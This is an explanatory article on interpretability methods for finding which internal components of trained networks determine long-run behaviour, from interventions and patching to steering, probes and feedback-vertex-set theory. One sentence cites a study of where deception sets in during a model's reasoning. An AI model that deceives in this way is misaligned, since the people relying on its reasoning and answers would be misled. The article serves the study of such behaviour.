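# Identifying Which Internal Components of a Trained Network Causally Fix Its Long-Run Behaviour

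## What it means for a component to fix long-run behaviour

Some parts of a trained neural network affect only what the network does next, while others determine how it ends up behaving over a whole game, conversation or task. Telling them apart is a problem in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually change one part of the network while it runs, leave the rest alone, and compare the result with an untouched run. Comparing only the next output takes the least computation, but that output can be a poor predictor of what the network does fifty steps later.

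A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a game screen or a text cut into short pieces called tokens. It passes them through a series of layers and produces a probability for each possible next action or token. The weights are the multipliers in this arithmetic. Training adjusts them until the outputs score well, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so they differ between inputs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has its own vector of activations. Each layer adds to that vector twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a small feed-forward network that processes the token by itself.

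A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a single unit, an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer), a direction in activation space, or a set of weights. Usage varies. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use the word mostly for neurons and attention heads, and admit that this is imprecise.

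When a network plays a game or writes text, each output changes the game state or lengthens the text, and the result becomes the next input, until the game or text ends. One complete run is called a rollout. The network usually samples its actions from the probabilities it computes, so the same starting point can lead to many different rollouts, and a claim about behaviour is a claim about their distribution.

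### An agent in a corridor

A toy example shows the difference between the next step and the long run. An agent starts at position x = 0 in a corridor and moves at most one square per step. It has two internal units. The goal unit g holds the number 5 until something overwrites it. The motor unit m takes a new value at every step, m = sign(g − x), which is +1 (move right) if the goal lies to the right, −1 (move left) if it lies to the left, and 0 (stay) at the goal. Without intervention, the agent takes five steps to the right and stops at 5.

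An intervention sets a component to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream recompute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a suitably exogenous causal process that need not involve human action. "Exogenous" means that the new value comes from outside the system's own workings, which distinguishes an intervention from an observation. In runs without intervention, m equals −1 only when the agent is to the right of its goal. Someone who only recorded such runs would learn that m = −1 goes with having overshot, but not what m does. Setting m to −1 at x = 0 creates a case that the records do not contain. The standard notation is do(m = −1) for the intervention and m = −1 for an observed value.

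Interventions matter because they give access to counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition, under which an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Suppose E is the agent ending at 5. If g had been 8, the agent would have ended at 8, so E depends on g. If m had been −1 at the first step, the agent would have gone to −1, turned round, and still ended at 5, two steps late, so E does not depend on m's value at that step.

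### Next-step and long-run effects

Both kinds of effect compare two probability distributions, one with the intervention and one without. Write h for everything that has happened so far, c for the component and c′ for the value that the experimenter gives it. The next-step effect is the difference between

P(next action | h) and P(next action | h, do(c = c′)).

The long-run effect is the difference between

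P(Y | h) and P(Y | h, do(c = c′)),

where Y is an outcome measured over the whole rollout or at its end, such as the final position, the score of a game, or whether a conversation ended in a refusal. One way to put a number on the difference is total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Another is to compare averages. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component as the value of some metric on a normal run minus its value when the experimenter sets the component to something else. Nothing in that formula says how far downstream the metric has to sit. With the probability of the next token as metric it gives a next-step effect, and with the final score of a regenerated rollout it gives a long-run one.

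The corridor has no randomness, so every total variation distance in it is either 0 or 1. Reversing m once has a next-step effect of 1 and a long-run effect of 0 on the agent's position after 20 steps. Overwriting g with 8 has a next-step effect of 0, since the agent moves right either way, and a long-run effect of 1.

| Intervention at the start | Next move | Position after 3 steps | Position after 20 steps |
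|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | 3 | 5 |
| Set m to −1 for one step | left | 1 | 5 |
| Overwrite g with 8 | right | 3 | 8 |
| Hold m at −1 throughout | left | −3 | −20 |

An experimenter who measures after three steps would conclude that the motor unit matters and the goal unit does not, but one who measures after twenty would conclude the opposite about the first two interventions. The choice of Y matters as much as the choice of horizon. If Y is the time of arrival rather than the place, a single reversal of m has a lasting effect, because the agent reaches 5 at step 7 instead of step 5. (Lewis later widened his account to cover influence on how or when an event occurs.) So the claim that a component fixes long-run behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome and when it is measured.

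The gap between the two effects also appears in trained networks. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict how a game or simulation will unfold and take each prediction as input to the next. In the model STORM, on the platform game CoinRun, the researchers replaced an internal state once with the state computed from the real game frame. Accuracy on the terrain rose from 72.2% to 96.4% in the prediction made at that step, a gain of about 24 points. Eight steps later, with no further editing, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in an unedited run with the same actions and random noise, so the gain had shrunk to about 9 points. But in another world model, DIAMOND, on a pole-balancing task, the same kind of edit produced a gain of 6.0 points at the moment of the edit and an average gain of 9.0 points over the next eight steps.

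Measuring a long-run effect therefore requires regenerating the rest of the rollout after the intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games between language-model agents. An altered action changes the history that all later decisions depend on, so an experimenter who shifts one output score without replaying what follows may miss the effect on the whole game.

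### One-off and sustained interventions

The last row of the table makes it hard to sort components into two groups. Holding m at −1 at every step determines where the agent ends up just as surely as changing g does. The difference is whether the intervention is one-off (made at a single step) or sustained (repeated at every step).

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction exactly. The paper studies interventions from outside an AI agent, such as reviewing a proposed action before it goes through, but the definitions also apply to internal components. Let Y(1; π) be the final outcome if the experimenter intervenes now and then follows the rule π for any later interventions, and let Y(0; π) be the outcome if the experimenter does not intervene now but then follows the same rule. The expected difference, E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h], is the "blip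 effect" of intervening at this point. If π is "never intervene again", the blip is the effect of a one-off intervention. A blip measured while later interventions continue at random is a different quantity. For a sustained intervention, the paper defines the policy gain as the difference between following a rule from beginning to end and never intervening.

The policy gain need not equal the sum of the blips, because each intervention changes the situations in which later ones take place. The corridor is an extreme case. If m is set to −1 at only one of the first nineteen steps, the agent is still at 5 after step 20. If m is set to −1 only at the twentieth step, the agent ends at 4 because it has no time to recover. The twenty one-off effects on final position therefore add up to −1, but holding m at −1 for all twenty steps moves the final position from 5 to −20, a change of −25.

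A single write to g lasts, unlike a single write to m, only because g stores its value. If the agent instead read its goal from a sign on the wall at every step, overwriting g once at the start would do nothing, since 8 and 5 lie in the same direction from 0. Bringing the agent to 8 would then require a sustained intervention. A null result from a one-off intervention may mean that the component does not affect the outcome, or that the network refreshes it from somewhere else.

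Language models mix the two arrangements. They compute new activations for each new token, but they also store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which the model reads when processing later tokens. A change at one token can therefore affect later ones. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested how much of such a change persists. They applied steering directions, which are vectors that push behaviour one way when added to the activations, either throughout generation or for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across five tasks and four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, brief steering often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, though continuous steering was stronger in some settings. Two of the tasks concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem. The model gives that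 answer only after writing out its reasoning, so the effect of brief steering had to last through a stretch of generation without steering.

Zhu and Zhu leave open how the steering effect survived. The altered internal state may have persisted, or the steering may have changed the first few words, which then served as context for the rest. In their smaller setting, Yao and colleagues could separate such routes by restoring one part of the state at a time to its original value and seeing how much of the gain disappeared. The effect travelled through the newest generated frame in the model DIAMOND, through recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both in STORM.

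### What determines a mind's effects

These definitions provide a way to measure a component's influence on an outcome, but they do not establish what would count as a satisfying explanation of why a system ends up where it does. In April 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then an AI alignment researcher, asked a very general version of that question: what determines a mind's effects? By effects he meant the difference between the world with the mind in it and the world without it, and he was asking about their direction, not their size.

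One reply is that every neuron or transistor, together with everything the mind encounters, determines a mind's long-run behaviour. Benson-Tilsen grants that this is a sufficient cause but rejects it as an answer, since pointing to a whole computer doesn't help someone who asks where in it the addition happens. Finding a minimal set of causes may not help either. If most parts influence most others, the minimal set may still include nearly everything, and identifying a tangled subset of parts doesn't show how changing it would alter the result. Another reply is to run the mind, watch what it does, adjust it and run it again. He says the question needs no answer if this can be done for every case, but even a program that sorts lists has too many cases. The corridor agent is small enough to test from every square, but a language model is too large to test exhaustively, so a claim about one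 of its components is most useful when it predicts rollouts that nobody has run.

He also excludes effects that the mind may later undo, such as the agent's single step to the left. A mind pursuing a goal takes many intermediate steps toward it, and might later reverse any effect that is reversible.

He wants an element that is small compared with the whole mind but decisive, so that anyone who knows it can predict the outcome while ignoring most other details. Other parts must not override it. An element that directly specifies actions tends to be overridden by whatever organises the mind at a deeper level, much as g overrides a one-step change to m on the next step. He also requires that a person be able to use the element to specify the outcome they want, and he doubts that weights or neurons meet this requirement. This is a serious concern for experiments on components, because most of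 those components are units or directions with no obvious translation into outcomes. The goal unit meets the requirement because it holds a position, and the result is also a position. In a trained network, the closest equivalent may be an internal plan, such as that of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, draws a similar distinction between causes. He asks whether a causal relation is stable, meaning it continues to hold when background conditions change, and whether it is proportional, meaning changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect without irrelevant detail. By these tests, g does better than a motor unit m held at −1. When g is 8, the agent ends at square 8 from any starting square, given enough time. Square 8 is then an attractor, a state to which a system returns from many starting points. Each value of g has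 its own end point. When m is held at −1, the end point depends on where the agent began and how long it ran, and m has only three possible values.

In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), written that June, Benson-Tilsen objected that his own question was too narrow, because asking for a "rudder" suggests that every mind has a slot for a goal. He separated the element that specifies the goal (the telopheme) from the smallest set of other structures that make this specification count as a goal (the telophore). In the corridor, the telopheme is the number in g, and the telophore includes the rule by which m compares g with x. Without that rule, g would not affect the agent's behaviour. Damage to either would change where the agent ends up, but only g specifies the square, so a large long-run effect does not by itself show that a component specifies the outcome. He added that humans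 have no telopheme, at least not yet.

Benson-Tilsen conceded from the start that there may be no answer, and that some minds may contain no small element that determines their effects. The effects might instead depend on a tendency, an equilibrium, or a centre of control that keeps shifting. In the discussion below his February 2026 post *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth doubted that the question has a clean answer in general, and asked what determines the course of an embryo's development, or of an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen, who called the question "more or less totally unaddressed", replied that these are poor comparisons, because an embryo is fairly easy to knock off course and will not correct itself, whereas a mind can to a large degree aim itself. He accepted that one may not need to understand all minds in order to understand one. That helps an experimenter, who has a particular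 network with fixed weights and can test for this self-correction directly by pushing the system off course and watching whether it returns.

A reader of the original essay also objected to calling effects "final", arguing that nothing is reversible in a timeless view of the universe and that everything may end in disorder in the very long run. The reader suggested speaking instead of a first-order approximation to the direction of the effects in space and time. Benson-Tilsen agreed that "reversible" needs more explanation, but thought the ordinary intuition was sound until shown otherwise, and said that the relevant order of events need not be physical time. The problem is milder for a network, because rollouts end, or the experimenter can choose a horizon and report whether changing it changes the result. In the corridor, at every horizon from step 7 onwards, overwriting g changes the final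 position, while reversing m once at the start does not.

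## Choosing what to measure and which components to test

Before intervening on a network, an experimenter must choose which outcome Y to record, how long to run each rollout, which situations to start from, and what kind of component to change. This was easy for the corridor agent, which had two units and one obvious outcome. A trained network has thousands of candidate components and many plausible outcomes, and a poor choice can produce a clear result that doesn't explain the behaviour of interest.

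### Outcome, time span and situations

Scores for single steps can disagree with scores for whole rollouts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B mazes drawn as text and asked for one move at a time. Some mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. With the key present, 76.0% of moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 74.3% in the same mazes without it, but only 71.4% of runs reached the goal, compared with 75.5%. Each condition had about a hundred runs, so both gaps may be noise. Still, a researcher who scored only individual moves would have concluded that the key, if anything, helped.

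The probability of the next action can be a misleading measure for a model that reasons before it acts. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move, so the probability of that move is close to 1 even if the model would choose differently on another run. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the agent on each maze repeatedly and counted how often it chose each move.

In *DISTRACT*, Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured outcomes over whole rollouts. They studied five trackers that follow an object through a video with the help of a text description. They classified every frame after the first by whether the tracker was on the target, on a chosen distractor, or somewhere else, or gave no usable position. They kept frames without a usable position in the total, so an intervention that made the tracker stop giving positions could not be mistaken for an improvement. After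 changing an internal state, they let tracking continue and averaged the result over the rest of the video.

A time limit can cause an agent that is only delayed to be counted as having failed. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out agents stuck moving back and forth. Under that rule, the corridor agent would have seven steps to reach square 5. It would need all seven if its motor unit were reversed once. After two reversals it would need nine and count as having failed, even though its goal had not changed.

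The situations tested limit what a result can show. When Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed their mazes, or swapped start and goal, they found no significant change in performance. But when they put a useless key in a maze without a door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. If a researcher uses only mazes where the goal is the one notable object, a component that seems to carry the goal's location might instead carry the location of any notable object. Telling these apart would require mazes that contain both a goal and a decoy.

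### Kinds of component

Mueller and colleagues compare kinds of component mainly by how fine-grained they are and how many there are to search. Whole layers are the coarsest. There are few of them, so even slow methods are practical, and layers are a good place to start for someone who doesn't know where to look. But a layer carries many kinds of information at once, so changing it tends to have side effects, and a positive result shows which layer matters without explaining why.

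Single units are much finer, and a researcher can still list them all and test each one. Their main drawback is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents each concept as a direction across many units. This lets it store far more concepts than it has units, provided few concepts are active at a time. Testing groups of units doesn't solve the problem of mixed responses, and n units have 2ⁿ possible groups. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image or board, the usual choice is a channel, the full grid of values that one filter produces. Channels suit board-like games, including Sokoban, where researchers have used probes to look for plans square by square.

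Attention heads are also easy to list, and there are far fewer of them than units. They are especially relevant to long-run effects in a transformer, because only attention carries what the network computed at earlier tokens to later ones. However, a head's output is a whole vector that usually serves several purposes, and other heads may compensate when a researcher removes it.

A direction is a weighted combination of units, d = αa₁ + βa₂ + …, and may match a single concept better than any unit does. But there are infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs an extra procedure to choose the weights, and that procedure can introduce errors. Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, Mueller and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace.

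Most of this research concerns activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the field has paid little attention to weights, although they implement a network's mechanisms. One weight-based component that can be tested is the task vector, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from. An edit to the weights acts at every step of every rollout, so it is a sustained intervention by default. Weights are therefore well suited to studying traits that last across conversations, but poorly suited to finding when a decision forms.

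In a language model, the researcher must also choose the tokens at which to intervene, and choosing too few can hide a component's influence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the attention output of layer 18 seemed unimportant when patched at any one token, but became a major contributor when patched at all 34 token positions together. Its influence was apparently spread over several tokens, in amounts too small to see separately.

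Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the type of component to suit the aim. Heads and layers may be enough for locating a behaviour. Researchers with a hypothesis about a variable inside the network can search for a subspace that carries it, while those without one can start from an automatically learned set of directions. Sharkey and colleagues are more sceptical of components defined by the architecture, such as heads and layers, and consider how to divide up a network an unsolved problem. A null result for one kind of component is therefore weak evidence about the others.

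### Finding candidates

The most direct way to look for a piece of information is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from stored activations. If the probe does well on unseen examples, the activations contain the information in some form. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes produce many false positives, because activations can correlate with a concept without contributing to its effect on behaviour.

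In the corridor, a unit can predict the agent's final position without determining it. Suppose the agent starts at 0 and the goal is at either 5 or −5. On the first step, the motor unit m is +1 if the goal is at 5 and −1 if it is at −5, so a probe on m predicts the final position perfectly. Yet reversing m on that step does not change where the agent ends up.

An even simpler method is to take two sets of runs, A and B, that differ in the property of interest, and subtract the average activations:

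d = mean(a | A) − mean(a | B).

This needs no training, and the researcher can add d to the activations later as a steering direction. But d captures everything that differs between the sets. If the prompts in A are also longer or more polite, d will partly represent length or politeness. In the corridor, subtracting the activations in runs with goal −5 from those in runs with goal 5 gives a difference of 10 in g and 2 in m, so d would include both units.

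Probes and differences of means require the researcher to name a property in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector x from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cirillo and colleagues give its equations as

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec,

where h holds the feature values, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

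‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Each column of W_dec is a candidate direction. To change feature i from hᵢ to hᵢ′, a researcher can add (hᵢ′ − hᵢ) times its column to the original x. This preserves the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. In a long rollout, this error would enter again at every token. The autoencoder may also lack the feature that a study needs. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while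 ones trained on text in chat format did.

### Screening with gradients

These methods find information that is present, which leaves open whether it has any effect. The direct test is to patch each candidate and measure the change in some metric M. If a is a component's normal activation and a′ its replacement, the exact effect is Δ = M(a′) − M(a). As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, this takes a separate run of the network for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the slope of M at the normal activation:

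Δ ≈ ∇ₐM(a) · (a′ − a).

Cirillo and colleagues say the method takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass that computes the gradients for all components together.

The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between a and a′. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared this estimate with exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, so a shortlist of the top twenty by gradient would have left it out.

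Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the component. With δ = a′ − a, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, the largest term missing from the first-order estimate is ½δᵀHδ. They compute it with one additional backward pass and divide its size by that of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flagged components were false alarms.

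A flat slope causes the worst underestimates. Suppose the corridor's motor unit were smooth, m = tanh(g − x), and let M be its value on the first step. At g = 5 and x = 0, the curve's slope is only about 0.0002. Changing g to −5 changes M by about −2, from about +1 to about −1, but the gradient estimate is −0.002. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes integrated gradients as the remedy, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. With enough points between g = 5 and g = −5, the average would include the steep middle of the curve and recover the full change.

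### Why late effects escape

Improving the gradient estimate doesn't help if M is measured too early. Setting g to 8 makes the corridor agent end up in a different place but doesn't change its first move, so the gradient estimate and the exact effect on m are both close to zero. Screens for language models often have this limitation. Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct next token, and one of the methods in *Beyond Patching* measures how far the whole next-token distribution shifts.

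A transformer can also compute something at one token and use it only at later tokens, through the key-value cache. If the current output does not depend on the result, the gradient of that output with respect to it is exactly zero. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such computation pre-caching. Their alternative hypothesis, "breadcrumbs", is that the features most useful for the current token also help later. To compare the two, they trained models with no incentive to prepare for later tokens. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. Ordinary language models fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis better, though pre-caching increased with model size. So a next-token screen may find many of the components that matter later, but it is likely to miss more of them in larger models.

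The obvious fix is to measure M later, for instance as the log-probability of a later sentence, and to let the gradient flow back through the cache. A related problem is that an effect can be spread over many tokens. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of where deception sets in during a model's reasoning, sums each head's estimate over all the tokens of a sentence, because it had traced the decision to a sentence rather than a single token.

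Both methods hold the text fixed, so they miss any effect that works by changing the next few words. An identity from reinforcement learning does include this route. If the researcher adds a small multiple α of a direction to the activations, then

dE[Y]/dα = E[ Y · Σₜ d log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)/dα ],

where x₁, x₂, … are the sampled tokens and Y is the outcome of the whole rollout. The sum has one term for each token, so the estimate becomes very noisy in long rollouts, and it still applies only to small changes. Gradients are therefore best for drawing up a generous shortlist, which the researcher then tests by regenerating rollouts.

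### Readable information that does not govern behaviour

In the video trackers that Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar studied, intervening at the layers where probes were most accurate did little to change tracking. The probes were trained to tell whether a tracker had received a correct description or one that matched the distractor. In Molmo2, probe accuracy peaked at layer 21, at 63% compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the state at that layer with one from a run with the correct description had little effect on tracking. At layer 6, where the probe could not reliably tell the descriptions apart, the same replacement moved the tracker from the distractor back to the target in 8 of 11 videos. The probe used only a pooled summary of each layer, while the replacement used the full state, which may explain some of the mismatch.

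The success at layer 6 is ambiguous because states from runs with an unrelated description worked about as well, with no significant difference. Layer 6 therefore affects which object the tracker follows, but removing the misleading description may be enough to correct the tracker's choice.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on their maze agent's activations to predict what occupied each square. They recorded the activations at three formatting tokens just before the model began to reason, and again just after it finished. On 11 × 11 mazes, a two-layer probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear one for 39.1%. The probe found the true goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it.

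Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so its early guesses could not influence its later ones. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after reasoning, and 42% of the time using activations from before. However, activations from before reasoning gave better results for the first five moves together, with all five correct 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction.

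On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but at every maze size the real maze explained the moves at least slightly better than the decoded one. They attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single most likely square. It could also mean that the agent chose its moves using information the probe did not capture.

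Arghal and colleagues' interventions did not settle whether the decoded maps cause the model's behaviour, which they leave as an open problem. They took pairs of mazes that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23. The predicted move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It did change when they copied all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the answer. However, replacing every layer at the maze tokens is close to giving the model the other maze, so that result provides little evidence about which component matters.

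### The gap between belief and action

In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, took up this problem with the same model. They used one 9 × 9 maze in which the agent had to fetch a key and pass a locked door, and collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. From the activations they decoded a belief q, a probability for each possible state of the maze. From the agent's choices they estimated a value g for each state. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, the belief–action gap is

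R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

with both averages taken over q. It is the value lost by taking a instead of the best action under the decoded belief.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the agent's actions became more consistent with its decoded beliefs. This happened even though those beliefs became less precise, with the probe's accuracy for the agent's exact square falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. The numbers depend on a rough model of the agent's preferences, though, which predicted only 29% of unseen actions before reasoning and 45% after.

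The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. They also asked it simple questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of these answers changed between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In three cases the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

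To test for causes, Okcu and colleagues edited the written reasoning and the hidden activations. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. They also edited the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a readout could predict how decided the model was.

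| Edit | Forced move changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, eventual move's probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Added sentence, eventual move's probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Whole 12-token state replaced, best layer tested | 20.8% |
| Direction associated with the intended move added | 3.6% |
| Random direction of the same size added | 3.6% |
| Low-dimensional part of the state replaced | 0% |

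Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect of the sentence naming a move came from its content. But the comparison with the hidden edits is uneven, because every layer processes the added sentence, whereas the hidden edits leave the earlier reasoning in the key-value cache, where the model can still read it. The readout also predicted how settled the model's choice was, not which move it would choose, so there was no strong reason to expect the location it used to control the move. Okcu and colleagues say their results do not show that the hidden information has no causal role, and that they had no steering direction known to work in this model to check their method against.

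All these edits were scored on a forced next move. At each decision, the model's input included the current maze and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves. A one-off edit could therefore affect later decisions only by changing the agent's position, whether it held the key or whether the door was open. The corridor agent that reads its goal from a sign at every step is similar. To find a component that determines the destination here, a researcher would have to repeat the edit at every decision and record where the runs end.

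## What the wiring diagram can show

All the methods so far require measuring a working network. For a broad class of systems, we can use a theorem to identify, from the wiring diagram alone, units that are certain to fix the long-run state. The wiring diagram lists which units directly influence which. The theorem comes from mathematical biology, where researchers often know which genes regulate one another but not the equations. It gives "these units fix the long-run state" an exact meaning, but it is of little direct use for densely connected trained networks.

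### Attractors and feedback loops

An attractor can be a single state, like the corridor agent's goal square, or a set of states. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) lists the common simple kinds, including the fixed point, where the system stops changing, and the limit cycle, where it repeats the same sequence for ever. People also use the word more loosely, such as for themes that long chatbot conversations drift towards. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. If a system has several attractors, the main question about its long-run behaviour is which one it will reach.

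A feedback loop is a path of influences that leads from a unit back to itself. In a system without loops, influence passes through once and the starting state eventually stops having any effect, so there is only one attractor. A system with several attractors must therefore have at least one loop that preserves the difference between them.

A feedback vertex set is a set of units whose removal leaves no loops. In a ring where A influences B, B influences C and C influences A, removing any one of the three is enough. If two rings share a unit, removing that unit breaks both. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* notes that there are often several smallest sets. Finding a smallest set is computationally hard in general, but fast approximate algorithms exist.

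### The theorem

Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics and control at feedback vertex sets. I*, proved the central result. It applies to systems in which each unit changes at a rate that depends on its own value and its inputs:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(t, xᵢ, inputs to i).

Kondo, in *An Extension of the Fiedler-Mochizuki Theory for Regulatory Networks of ODEs*, requires each Fᵢ to have continuous derivatives. Every solution must eventually enter the same bounded region and stay there, and within that region each unit's sensitivity to its inputs must be limited. The functions can take any form that meets these conditions.

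Self-loops need a special rule because almost every unit's rate of change depends on its own value. A unit satisfies the decay condition if ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ ≤ −a for some positive a throughout the region. When the inputs to such a unit are held fixed, the effect of its starting value fades, and the diagram omits its self-loop. A unit that fails the condition keeps its self-loop, so every feedback vertex set must contain it. A unit that simply holds a value, like the corridor agent's goal unit, always fails the condition.

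Now take any two solutions x and x̃ of the same system, and a set of units J. The theorem concerns the following implication:

if xⱼ − x̃ⱼ → 0 for every j in J, then xᵢ − x̃ᵢ → 0 for every unit i.

This holds for every allowed choice of the functions Fᵢ if and only if J is a feedback vertex set.

To prove the "if" half, remove J. No loops remain, so the other units can be numbered in such a way that each receives input only from J and from lower-numbered units. Let wₖ be the difference between the two solutions at unit k. It obeys

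dwₖ/dt = −aₖ(t)wₖ + Σⱼ bₖⱼ(t)wⱼ,

where aₖ is at least a and the bₖⱼ are bounded. All inputs to unit 1 come from J, where the differences vanish. The sum therefore goes to zero, the decay term removes what is left, and w₁ goes to zero too. Unit 2 receives input only from J and unit 1, so the same argument applies to it, and so on through the list.

For the "only if" half, suppose J misses a loop. It is then possible to choose functions that make this loop store one bit. With two units,

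dx/dt = −x + tanh(2y),  dy/dt = −y + tanh(2x)

has one stable state with both units near 0.96 and another with both near −0.96. Let every unit outside the loop decay to zero whatever its inputs. Two solutions can then agree on all of J and still differ permanently on the loop. For a missed self-loop, dx/dt = x − x³ does the same job, with stable states at 1 and −1.

### A small network by hand

A continuous version of the corridor agent, similar in structure to a two-unit example of Kondo's, shows how this works:

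dg/dt = g − g³/25,  dx/dt = tanh(g − x).

The goal unit g settles at 5 if it starts above zero and at −5 if it starts below. The position x moves towards g at a speed of at most 1. The derivative in the decay condition for g is 1 − 3g²/25, which equals 1 at g = 0, so g has a self-loop. The derivative for x is −(1 − tanh²(g − x)), which is always negative and stays away from zero in any bounded region, so x has no self-loop. The only other influence runs from g to x. The smallest feedback vertex set is therefore {g}, and two runs whose goal units both approach 5 will end in the same place wherever they began.

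With these particular equations, you can also read g from the long-run value of x, because the agent ends up at its goal. But holding x at −5 does not change g, and the agent returns to 5 when released, so x predicts the outcome without controlling it.

Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, explain why a feedback vertex set gives both prediction and control. Overriding a unit cuts every influence on it, so overriding the whole set leaves a system without loops, which has only one attractor. If the override follows the values those units take in some attractor of the original system, that attractor is still a solution, so it must be the one that remains, and the whole system converges to it. The theory doesn't cover overrides that only approximate those values.

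The theorem can fail when units respond with a delay. In Kondo's example, dz₁/dt = z₁ − z₁³ and dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁², and z₁ alone determines the long-run state. But if the second unit responds to its own value from π/2 time units ago, z₁ = 0 allows both z₂ = 0 and z₂ = cos t, two solutions that never converge to each other. (This version violates the boundedness condition, but Kondo fixes this with an extra term that acts only at large values.) Kondo restores the theorem by giving a self-loop to any unit whose delayed response is too strong or too slow. In this example, the second unit needs a self-loop when the delay is π/2 but not when it is 1.

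### Seven units of a biological clock

Liu and Barabási describe applying the method to a model of the daily rhythm in mice. The model has 21 units and hundreds of parameters, and with one choice of parameters it has two stable oscillations, P1 and P2. One feedback vertex set has seven units: PER1, PER2, CRY1, CRY2, RORc, CLK and BMAL1. To move the model from P1 to P2, researchers first computed the time course of these seven units in P2. They then started the other 14 units at a point on P1 and forced the seven to follow their P2 time courses. The 14 left P1 and quickly converged to P2.

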